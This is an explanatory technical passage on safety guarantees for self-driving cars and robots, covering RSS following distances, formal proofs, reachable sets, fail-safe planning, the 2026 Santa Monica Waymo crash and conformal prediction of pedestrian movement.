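If the result is negative, the formula sets the distance to zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough only if b_r is smaller than b_f. In that case, once the two cars have the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, because the front car slows faster. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

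Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at 8 or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking, reaches 21 metres per second, and covers another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

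The table varies one input at a time. The last column gives the traffic a lane can carry if every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

| Inputs | Gap (m) | Gap (s) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 | 2.3 | 1,440 |
| Response takes 1 s | 56.5 | 2.8 | 1,180 |
| Rear car may brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
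| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 | 3.3 | 1,030 |
| Rear car may brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 | 4.8 | 720 |

The rear car's braking matters most. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly adds only 25 metres to the gap, because the formula subtracts only the front car's stopping distance. But the gap grows without limit as the rear car's assumed braking weakens, because the second step divides by b_r. If b_r falls from 4 to 2, the gap more than doubles and the lane carries less than half as many cars. A rear car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres on a road where b_r is only 2 hits the stationary front car at almost 15 metres per second, with half its kinetic energy left.

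Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, interprets b_r as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The car can then brake harder than b_r on a dry road, but on a slippery one, 4 metres per second squared may be more than the tyres can deliver.

The two-second rule that many drivers learn matches the first row only at this speed. With the same inputs, the formula gives a minimum gap of 1.4 seconds at 10 metres per second and 2.6 seconds at 30. When two cars meet head-on in a single lane, their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling, so they need 131 metres between them if each is travelling at 20 metres per second. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side should brake harder than the other.

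### Friction, slopes and strangers' brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what the inputs to RSS depend on. Intel and Mobileye were already running RSS in their test cars by then. Intel paid for the research and employed Weast.

Tyres can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the force pressing them onto it, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On level ground this limits braking to μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, so the limit falls to g(μ cos θ − sin θ). In the example, a 10% descent reduces the rear car's maximum braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared and the front car's from 8 to 7, so the required gap grows from 40 to about 55 metres. If μ is below 0.1, as it can be on ice, a car on that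 slope cannot stop, so no gap is long enough.

Turning also uses grip, which leaves less for braking. A car going round a curve with a radius of 133 metres at 20 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the tyres can supply 5 metres per second squared in total, 4 are left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. Banked curves and soft suspension complicate the calculation.

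The following car's own condition is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues note that its brakes can fade as they heat up or get wet from a puddle, and that its tyres can be cold or worn. The condition of the car in front is even less certain. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or grippier tyres, and how hard it stops can depend on the driver's leg strength. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, but some on public roads probably can.

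A correct measurement may also go out of date during a stop. Suppose the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for one second and then runs onto ice, where it can brake at only 1. It would have needed a gap of 149 metres. Average figures for a stretch of road do not help much, because braking depends on the strip of road that each tyre runs over during the stop. In one case that Koopman and colleagues describe, the front car brakes in a track that traffic has cleared of snow, while the car behind, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. In another, the front car slides through an icy valley and up the far side, then slides backwards down again into the car that was following at a generous distance.

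### Dividing the operating conditions into small regions

Assuming the worst value for every variable everywhere would cover all this variation, but the gaps would be longer than people would accept in good conditions. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate that the gap must be 695 metres if the rear car may be on ice while the front car has good grip. On a good road, where the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, 40.5 metres is enough.

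The paper therefore divides the operational design domain into many small regions called micro-ODDs. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might be any hill with patches of ice. Each region has firm limits on friction, slope, braking and speed. Engineers prove the safe following distance for the worst case within those limits, and they can also test that case on a track. The car monitors which region it is in and applies that region's distance. If it is outside all the regions, it behaves defensively, usually by stopping.

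Splitting off a new region is worthwhile only if it shortens the following distance in a common situation and the car can detect when it is in that region, perhaps by testing its brakes from time to time. Rare conditions can share one cautious region. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a company could start with cars that stay below 20 kilometres per hour in most conditions and add faster regions as engineers validate them.

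The uncertainty has moved to the choice of region. Within a region the bound covers the worst case, but the overall claim is probabilistic because the car may have picked the wrong region. This seems to do more than shuffle uncertainty around, though the paper acknowledges that it might look that way. Thermometers, maps and other cars can help to establish whether there is ice on a particular bridge, whereas planning for the worst road in the country leads only to a gap of 695 metres. Indirect clues can also help. A ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely, so the car changes to a region with a much lower speed. The paper leaves the mathematics of choosing a region, on which the value of its proofs depends, to future work.

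The timing of the change matters as much as the choice. A car that keeps 40.5 metres on dry road and detects ice only once it is driving on it is about 650 metres too close. For 40.5 metres to be enough, the car would have to slow from 25 to about 7 metres per second, which takes about three seconds on dry road but more than half a minute on ice that limits braking to 0.05 g. Koopman and colleagues therefore have the car change regions before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Recognising that conditions have changed is a separate problem.

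### The missed overlap, and what proofs take as given

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula gets wrong. Suppose both cars again travel at 20 metres per second, but the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a negative number, so the safe distance is zero. Yet the rear car needs half a second to respond, and in that time it gains 0.75 metres on the front car. It gains a further 1.1 metres during the 0.75 seconds of hard braking it needs to match the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision. The original formula fails here because it compares only the positions where the cars would stop. The corrected formula also calculates the distance needed when the speeds match, and uses the larger of the two.

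This does not refute the original proof, which assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. But an engineer could violate that assumption without noticing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves suggest a higher braking value for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver. If such a car follows an old lorry and the engineer enters realistic values for both, the formula no longer applies.

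Computer-checked proofs require such assumptions to be stated explicitly. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) wrote RSS as a program that combines control decisions with continuous motion. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that it prevents collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. Their preconditions include the assumption about weaker brakes. The proof depends on showing that, at every moment of the drive, the rear car would stop behind the front car if both braked immediately at their assumed rates.

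They also proved that the distance is minimal. With any shorter gap, some behaviour that the assumptions allow ends in a crash. Shortening the gap therefore requires narrower assumptions or another way to avoid a crash, such as swerving, which Hasuo mentions as one extension of RSS.

The cars in this proof obey simple equations of motion without tyre friction, and the proof for sideways movement is still missing. To connect the model with working software, Strauss and Mitsch translated it into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and generated monitors that compare a car's behaviour with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

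According to Hasuo, any RSS proof reduces the question of whether there will be a collision to a condition that the car can check now. The proof assumes that other drivers behave responsibly and that no freak events occur. Each proof covers one kind of situation, such as following or merging, and a complete set for ordinary driving would be enormous. Proving that a whole self-driving system obeys the rules is harder still, because much of it consists of neural networks. Hasuo avoids this by dividing the work as in the delivery robot, where a checker applies the RSS condition and a simple fallback makes the proper response, so nobody has to prove anything about the planner.

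Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, worked through such a design for a car that must cross two lanes and stop at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. They split the manoeuvre into four stages and used a formal method called Event-B to derive when control must pass to the fallback. The model includes three other vehicles, all driving at constant speed. This assumption greatly simplifies the proof, but a real driver who sees a car merging may well slow down or speed up.

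These proofs also assume that measurements are correct. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, proposes two independent sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (laser ranging). He calculates that if each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, both do so together once in 100 million hours. This holds only if the errors are independent, but heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

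### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since a larger b_f makes the model more realistic but slows traffic. Weast adds that the right balance differs between countries. Regulators had done little of this by January 2022, when IEEE (2022), an engineering society that publishes technical standards, could cite only two examples. German rules let a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would lengthen the gap in the example by 5 metres. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping classify braking by the system at more than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

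IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), or IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions that a developer has to consider but does not prescribe RSS or any other model. For common situations, such as following another road user or approaching a junction with a blocked view, it names the quantities that need a limit. For following, that is the deceleration of the road user in front. For someone crossing the road, the quantities include their speed and direction. The limits should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and happening at a "credible or measurable rate".

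The standard gives the limits as symbols without values, so the developer has to choose the numbers, and published research leaves a wide range to choose from. A companion review of 30 documents found average walking speeds of around 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second for people crossing at junctions, and a maximum of 12.4 for people running across, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. A car would have to crawl if it allowed for that maximum at every kerb, but allowing only for the average would underestimate the speed of a large share of the people it met. IEEE's *WG*, the page of the responsible working group, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

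IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, published in April 2025 as IEEE 3321, describes how to find values for these assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation develops and validate them. A May 2026 amendment to IEEE 2846 covers more situations and more kinds of road user. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists the eight companies that vote in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia but not Mobileye. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend occasionally as observers. For now, the companies that build the cars largely decide what their cars may assume about other road users, although they know more about how people drive than most regulators do.

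### Blame and harm

The choice of values also determines who is at fault because, as Hasuo explains, a vehicle that keeps to the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident. He counts this in favour of RSS, since unclear liability discourages companies from deploying self-driving cars. Kobayashi and colleagues also consider formal limits on liability vital for manufacturers.

The objection is that a limit on blame protects the manufacturer but may not protect the people in the cars. Suppose the accepted maximum braking of a front car fell from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, with no change to the road or the brakes. The required gap in the example would shrink from 40 to 25 metres. If the front car then braked at 8 and the rear car at 4, they would collide at 11 metres per second, and the rear car would no longer be at fault under RSS.

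Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can answer that their own rules require more than staying blameless, since the fifth obliges a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Weast gives the example of a car that has a green light when another driver runs the red. Traffic law may put the fault on the other driver, but under RSS the car with the green light still has to give way. A car must also change lanes to avoid boxes falling off a lorry, if it can do so safely.

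This answers part of the objection. In the original example, suppose a boulder lands on the front car and stops it instantly, which no reasonable driver would plan for. The rear car has 40.4 metres. If it can brake at 7.3 metres per second squared, which a car with good brakes can often manage on dry asphalt, it stops in time, and the fifth rule requires it to try. If the road allows only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the front car at 14 metres per second even if it follows the rule. The duty to avoid accidents helps only when the car has braking or space in reserve, and RSS does not specify how much it must have. To turn the distance into a bound on harm, someone would have to measure how often drivers brake harder than the assumed limit, and how hard the car behind can brake on the road when they do.

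## Allowing for every movement a person could make, including people out of sight

A following distance suits traffic in lanes, where the main unknown is how hard the car in front will brake. A person on foot can stop, turn round or run in any direction, so engineers instead compute a reachable set. This is the area containing every position that a person or machine could occupy at a given time, within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. A car that stays out of everybody's reachable set until it has stopped cannot drive into anyone who keeps to those limits.

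### From a circle to a street

Suppose a person can move at up to 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. After 1.5 seconds, they could be anywhere within 4.5 metres of their starting point.

A limit on acceleration makes the circle smaller. If the person is standing still and can speed up by at most 3 metres per second each second, they need one second to reach full speed and cover only 1.5 metres in that time. After 1.5 seconds the radius is 3 metres instead of 4.5.

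If something is already moving, the circle of positions it could reach moves too. For an object with initial speed v and an acceleration of at most a in any direction, the circle's centre is vt ahead of the starting point after t seconds, and its radius is at²/2. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) uses this formula for cars, with a set to 10 metres per second squared. A car initially travelling at 10 metres per second is then within 5 metres of a point 10 metres ahead after one second, and within 20 metres of a point 20 metres ahead after two seconds.

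The circle must also allow for body size and measurement error. If a person's body extends 0.3 metres from its centre and the sensors may misplace that centre by 0.2 metres, the circle's radius grows from 4.5 to 5 metres and its area by almost a quarter.

The positions that real movements can lead to rarely form a circle. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) defines the reachable set of any system that obeys a differential equation as all the states that can result from any possible starting state and any permitted input, such as steering or braking. In general nobody can compute this set exactly, so software computes an enclosure, a slightly larger shape that is certain to contain it. The enclosure includes every position a person could reach, but its extra area may make a car brake for a position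 that nobody could reach.

The software also has to account for movement throughout each time interval. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels a metre in a tenth of a second. If the software compared positions only at the start and end of each interval, it could miss somebody who crossed the car's path in between.

These sets grow quickly. A person at the kerb of a street 7 metres wide may already be moving at 3 metres per second. With half a metre added for body and error, the set reaches the opposite kerb after 2.2 seconds. A car travelling at 9 metres per second (about 20 miles per hour) and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes slightly longer than that to stop. It can't plan to drive around the person, because by then the set spans the road. In a dense crowd, the sets may leave a robot no path.

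Allowing for every physically possible movement is even less practical in traffic. An oncoming car that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared can cross a 3.5-metre lane in less than a second, so a self-driving car that allowed for this could never use a two-way street. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore assume that other vehicles follow their lanes, never reverse and exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. Their software computes one area that contains every position a vehicle could reach under the acceleration limit, and another based on the lanes and the top speed, then keeps only their overlap. If the assumptions hold, the vehicle must be inside that overlap.

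*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) also defines its guarantee by lawful behaviour, calling a car legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. As with RSS, this is closer to a bound on blame than on harm. If an engineer assumes that pedestrians leave the pavement only at crossings, their reachable sets elsewhere can end at the kerb, and the car can pass them at normal speed. But the bound then doesn't cover anyone who steps into the road between crossings. The software can drop the assumption when it detects a foot on the road, but the car may already be too close to stop.

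### A plan with an exit attached

Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested such a check by driving a real car at Carnegie Mellon University, as described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. The car checks its plans while driving, instead of relying on a list of situations that engineers cleared beforehand. Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that every traffic situation is different, and that engineers would have too many to verify even after grouping similar ones.

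The simulated car that Orzechowski and colleagues used goes through the following steps ten times a second:

1. Predict. The software computes where each road user could be in every short interval until the car could reach a safe state.
2. Plan. The planner proposes a movement. It may use guesses about what other people will probably do, and good guesses make the ride smoother, but safety does not depend on them.
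3. Attach a fail-safe plan. The software keeps the first tenth of a second of the proposal and adds a manoeuvre from there to a safe state, usually a standstill.
4. Check. The software tests whether the combined plan overlaps anybody's reachable set in any interval.
5. Execute. If there is no overlap, the car drives the first tenth of a second and the cycle starts again. If there is one, the planner tries gentler proposals. If none passes, the car carries on with the last plan that did, which means that it starts the fail-safe manoeuvre.

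At 9 metres per second the car covers 90 centimetres per cycle, so it commits to less than a metre of its intended route at a time. However, it has to look ahead over the full time it would need to stop.

The more gently a car plans to brake, the further ahead in time it must predict where people could go. A car travelling at 9 metres per second takes 1.1 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the jogger can cover 3.4 metres in that time. Braking at 4 takes 2.25 seconds, enough for the jogger to cover 6.75 metres, and braking at 2 takes 4.5 seconds, enough for 13.5 metres. A gentler fail-safe plan therefore makes the sets larger, so the check fails more often and the car slows down more often. A car that plans to brake at 8 can drive more freely, but it throws its passengers forward whenever it has to use the plan. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 as a compromise.

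### Why the car stays safe from one cycle to the next

The argument is an induction, like the proofs for the delivery robot and for RSS. Suppose the car is following a plan that has passed the check. If a new plan passes in the next cycle, the car again has a checked plan that ends in a safe state. If no new plan passes, the old one is still valid, because its prediction covered everything that other road users could do until the car reached its safe state, including whatever they have done since. Either way, the car begins the following cycle with a valid plan, and the same reasoning applies.

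A forecast of what people will probably do would not support this argument. If a pedestrian did something unlikely, the old plan might lead the car into them just when the car had to use it.

The argument uses six assumptions:

- The car starts with a plan that has passed the check. A car whose software takes control in the middle of a junction may not have one.
- Other people stay within the assumed speeds, accelerations and traffic rules.
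- The sensors detect everyone in view and identify the areas that they can't see into, and any errors stay within the margins. Orzechowski and colleagues also rely on an accurate map and on the car knowing its place on it.
- The car can do what the plan requires. A plan to brake at 4 metres per second squared fails on ice that allows only 1.
- The switch to the fail-safe manoeuvre happens on time. If a check takes too long, the car can treat the proposal as rejected, so a slow computer need cost only progress.
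- The state at the end of the plan is safe. Stopping in its own lane usually is in town, but stopping across somebody else's lane is not, so a car must not enter a junction unless it can also get out.

The last assumption depends on who would be to blame for a collision. Another driver can hit a stationary car from behind, but Orzechowski and colleagues leave traffic behind the car out of the check because the driver behind would be at fault.

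Christian Pek gives three reasons why existing checks of this kind were not ready for real cars. They were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, they could not rule out that the car would eventually cause a collision, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed the check. Attaching a fail-safe plan that ends in a safe state addresses the last two problems, but computing time still depends on the number of road users and the shapes of the sets that describe their possible movements.

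Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their version, which adds a layer on top of an existing planner, in simulations of critical urban situations. TUM's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff as saying that the layer prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive worse. The last result is useful because one might expect worst-case sets to leave a car little room in a city. However, the results come from simulated streets and are reported by one of the method's inventors. Simulations can reveal mistakes in the software, but not how often real pedestrians break the rules that the sets assume.

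Later designs use the same basic approach. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes software that chooses among several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a plan and a fail-safe plan. One check covers whether the car can physically drive the plan and whether the plan obeys traffic rules. Another compares the fail-safe plan with the worst-case positions of other road users.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to driving decisions made by a language model. The software also computes the car's own reachable set and removes every position that another road user could occupy, which leaves the room the car has to manoeuvre. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out breaches of traffic rules, and uses the worst-case sets only for safety. In parallel, it computes fail-safe manoeuvres that bring the car to an "invariably safe" state, one that stays safe indefinitely.

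### People the car can't see

A person who steps out from behind a van was not in any of the sets that the car checked, so the induction argument fails. Orzechowski and colleagues fix this by assuming that someone is standing at the edge of the car's view, as the delivery robot does at the shop doorway. Anyone further back has to pass that edge before reaching the car's path, so one imaginary road user there covers everyone beyond the edge.

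The imaginary road users are vehicles. Each may be anywhere along the part of the edge of view that crosses a lane, may point up to 22.5 degrees to either side of the lane's direction, and may travel at any speed from zero to 10% over the limit. The software ignores edges that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or whose traffic has to give way. Keeping an unnecessary edge wastes computing time but does not weaken the bound.

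In one simulation, a car approaches a T-junction at 9 metres per second, and a container hides traffic on the main road until the car is about 2 metres from joining it. If the car doesn't plan for imaginary vehicles in the hidden area, it drives on at full speed for 2.1 seconds, detects a real vehicle and brakes as hard as it can, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts. If it does plan for them, it slows down in advance and stops to give way. Even when the main road is empty, it has to slow to 2.4 metres per second before it can see far enough to go.

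In another simulation, the car slows more than necessary when a passing vehicle blocks its view of a side road that had been partly visible. The software keeps no record of the earlier view, so it allows for traffic at any speed on the hidden road. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest keeping track of hidden areas, because a fast vehicle could not yet have reached every part of a stretch of road that was empty a second ago.

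All these simulations assume perfect detection up to 50 metres in every direction. If a real sensor mistook a hidden area for an empty one, the system would leave out the imaginary vehicle and lose the protection it provides.

### How fast to drive past a place where someone may be hiding

The same idea works for pedestrians. Suppose a bend or a wall hides the road beyond a distance D, and somebody may already be standing in the lane just past it. The car has to stop within D. If it reacts after a delay δ and then brakes at b, it needs vδ + v²/(2b), and solving for the speed gives

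v = √(b²δ² + 2bD) − bδ

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car may drive at 7.5 metres per second (17 miles per hour) if it can see 5 metres of clear road. With 10 metres it may drive at 25 miles per hour, and with 20 metres at 37.

A row of parked cars needs a different formula. As the car draws level with a gap between two of them, D shrinks to zero, and so does the permitted speed. A car following the formula could never drive past. But a person coming out of the gap still has to cross the space between the parked cars and the moving one. If that clearance is y and the person moves at V, they take y/V seconds. The car is stationary by then if

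v ≤ b(y/V − δ)

Unlike the formula for the delivery robot, this one has no term for the car's own travel, because the car drives along the row and gets no closer to it. The person may already be running when they come into view, so a limit on their acceleration doesn't help. The table gives the highest speeds in miles per hour, again for a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared.

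| Clearance | Person walks at 1.5 m/s | Person jogs at 3 m/s | Child runs at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 m | 20.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 m | 32.2 | 14.3 | 9.8 |

Increasing the clearance from 1 to 2 metres more than triples the speed at which the car can pass a possible jogger. A narrow street may not have room for this, and a car that allowed for a running child at every gap would be slower than someone on foot. Engineers therefore have to decide where hidden runners are likely enough to plan for. One obvious place is a street beside a school just before lessons start.

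### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board released its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

It was about 8:30 in the morning, clear and dry. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 miles per hour. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and entered the Waymo's lane. The car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

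The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 to under 6 mph before contact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo had to file with the regulator, lists a speed of 6 mph and places the crash within the system's operating conditions. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it doesn't show in the post how it calculated that figure.

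If the figures are right, the fast reaction made a large difference, because a car at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco also defends the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, saying that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

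Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model covers a driver's reaction only after the child becomes visible and leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. He considers a child appearing between vehicles at drop-off time an ordinary event that a careful driver prepares for. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might even have taken another route, and that older drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the regulator, asked Waymo to release the video.

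The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is asking much the same question as Koopman in an investigation it opened five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency notes the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby, and says it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It will also examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

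A slightly lower approach speed can be enough to prevent a collision. These figures are only illustrative, because neither the distance at which the girl became visible nor the car's braking is public. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car takes about 4.7 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour. A car that starts at 16 miles per hour can stop completely in that distance. Starting one mile per hour slower is enough because a car at 6 miles per hour needs only another 45 centimetres to stop. Other values for the delay and braking change the 4.7 metres but hardly affect the 16 miles per hour. At 15 miles per hour, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car in this example would have stopped with half a metre to spare.

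The same distance allows a rough check of the human comparison. A person braking equally hard would have to react in less than half a second to hit the girl at 14 miles per hour after 4.7 metres. That is quick for a human, so the real distance was probably longer or the model is based on other assumptions, but nobody outside the company can tell without the workings. A driver with that reaction time would have stopped within the 4.7 metres if they had been approaching at just under 13 miles per hour. This supports Koopman's argument, because slowing down a little beforehand can make up for a slower reaction.

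A strict worst-case bound would be far more restrictive. Assuming a person runs at 3 metres per second, the clearance formula allows a car to travel at 17 miles per hour only if it stays almost 3.5 metres from the queue, which is more than neighbouring traffic lanes normally allow. With 1.5 metres of clearance, the limit is about 5 miles per hour. Passing a queue 30 metres long at that speed takes about nine seconds longer than at 17. That delay seems minor at a school gate at half past eight, but slowing this much on every street with parked cars would make journeys much longer.

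Since the crash, Waymo (2026) has announced a new reference model, ReD, that might help settle what a careful driver would have done. The older model, NIEON, represents when a person might react to a threat. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes ReD, which also simulates how a driver revises their beliefs and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict entirely. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has made the research code available for academic use, so outside researchers can test it. Waymo's announcement does not include a result for the Santa Monica crash.

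## Predicting people's movements from data when behaviour changes

A worst-case set includes every movement a pedestrian could make, however unlikely, so a car that has to allow for a sprint into the road must crawl past a row of parked cars. Most people move far more predictably, and software trained on recordings of pedestrians can usually forecast closely where someone will be in a second or two. A forecast alone provides no bound, because its error could be any size. Conformal prediction adds a probabilistic bound by using the predictor's past errors to draw a region around the forecast.

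### From past errors to a region

Suppose a delivery robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and its engineers want a circle around that point that contains the person 95% of the time. They run the predictor on 199 recorded encounters that they did not use to train it, and measure the distance between each forecast and the person's actual position. They set the circle's radius to the 190th smallest of these errors. If that is 0.6 metres, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around every new forecast.

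The rule works because, if a new encounter has the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 190th smallest recorded error only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with K recorded errors and an error rate of δ, the engineers take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

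This argument does not depend on how people walk or how good the predictor is, although a poor predictor produces larger circles. It does require the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Successive frames of one video are not exchangeable, because someone who walks faster than forecast in one frame probably does so in the next.

A robot needs protection for a whole run, which contains many forecasts. If a run has 20 circles and each misses its person in 5% of runs, every run could contain a miss, because the misses may fall in different runs. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) therefore give each run a single score, which is its largest error across all moments, people and forecast lengths. Because forecasts get worse further ahead, they first divide each error by the typical error for forecasts that far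 ahead. If typical errors are 0.2 metres one second ahead and 0.6 metres three seconds ahead, and the 190th smallest score is 1.5, the circles have radii of 0.3 and 0.9 metres. The probability that every circle in a run contains its person is then at least 95%.

### Rare errors need many runs

An error rate of 5% is far too high for serious injuries. The lowest rate that 199 runs can support is one in 200, for which the radius is the largest recorded error. A rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 runs. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list of errors, so the circle has to be infinitely large. A fleet that meets 500 people a day coming out of shops would need about five and a half years to record that many encounters, and the street would change in the meantime. The radius would then equal the largest of those errors, which might come from someone sprinting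 or from a tracking fault.

Few misses end in contact. If one run in 1,000 has a miss and one miss in 1,000 ends in contact, there is one contact per million runs, but engineers need evidence for the second figure as well as the first. To show with 95% confidence that at most one miss in 1,000 ends in contact, they would have to observe about 3,000 misses without any contact, which takes about three million runs at that miss rate. They can avoid this only by causing misses on purpose, in simulation or with dummies on a test track, and then the claim depends on how realistic those tests are. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to frequent, mild events, such as a robot getting in somebody's way, than to deaths.

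### Planning around the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put such regions into a planner that uses model predictive control, which means that it plans several seconds ahead but replans after every step. As Rahaman and colleagues describe the approach, the robot repeats four steps:

1. It forecasts the position of each person at every moment up to its planning horizon.
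2. It draws the circle for that moment around each forecast.
3. It searches for the best plan that stays outside all the circles, with room for the bodies of the robot and the person.
4. It executes the first step of that plan.

Worst-case planning uses reachable sets for the same purpose, but they are far larger. After three seconds, a jogger's set has a radius of 9 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for the circle in the example.

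If every circle contains its person throughout the run and the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step, the robot hits nobody. The first condition holds with a probability of at least 95%. The second is an assumption, and in a dense crowd the circles may leave no way through. The proof doesn't cover that case, because this robot has no checked manoeuvre left over from the previous step, unlike the cars that keep a fail-safe plan in reserve.

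The 95% is an average over all runs from the same source as the data, so it doesn't give the probability for the particular person in front of the robot. It is also an average over the different recordings that could have been made. If many teams each recorded 199 encounters and drew their own circles, the circles would contain people 95% of the time on average, but a single team's figure would typically lie between 92% and 98%.

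### Where the guarantee fails

Present conditions may differ from those in the recorded data, which engineers call a distribution shift. Suppose people hurry in the rain and every prediction error grows by 30%. A circle of 0.6 metres then contains only those people whose error would have been below 0.46 metres in dry weather. If 80% of the recorded encounters had errors that small, the miss rate rises from 5% to 20%, and the calculation gives no sign of the change.

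People also react to the robot, so its own behaviour can cause a shift. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) trains its model of human movement on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so the recordings miss reactions such as people stepping aside for a robot or children running up to it. Recording people near a robot helps only partly. If the recorded robot always kept 3 metres away and the new circles let it pass at 1 metre, the recordings do not show how people react to a robot that close. New recordings would produce new circles, which would change the robot's path and people's reactions again. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts of this kind to future work.

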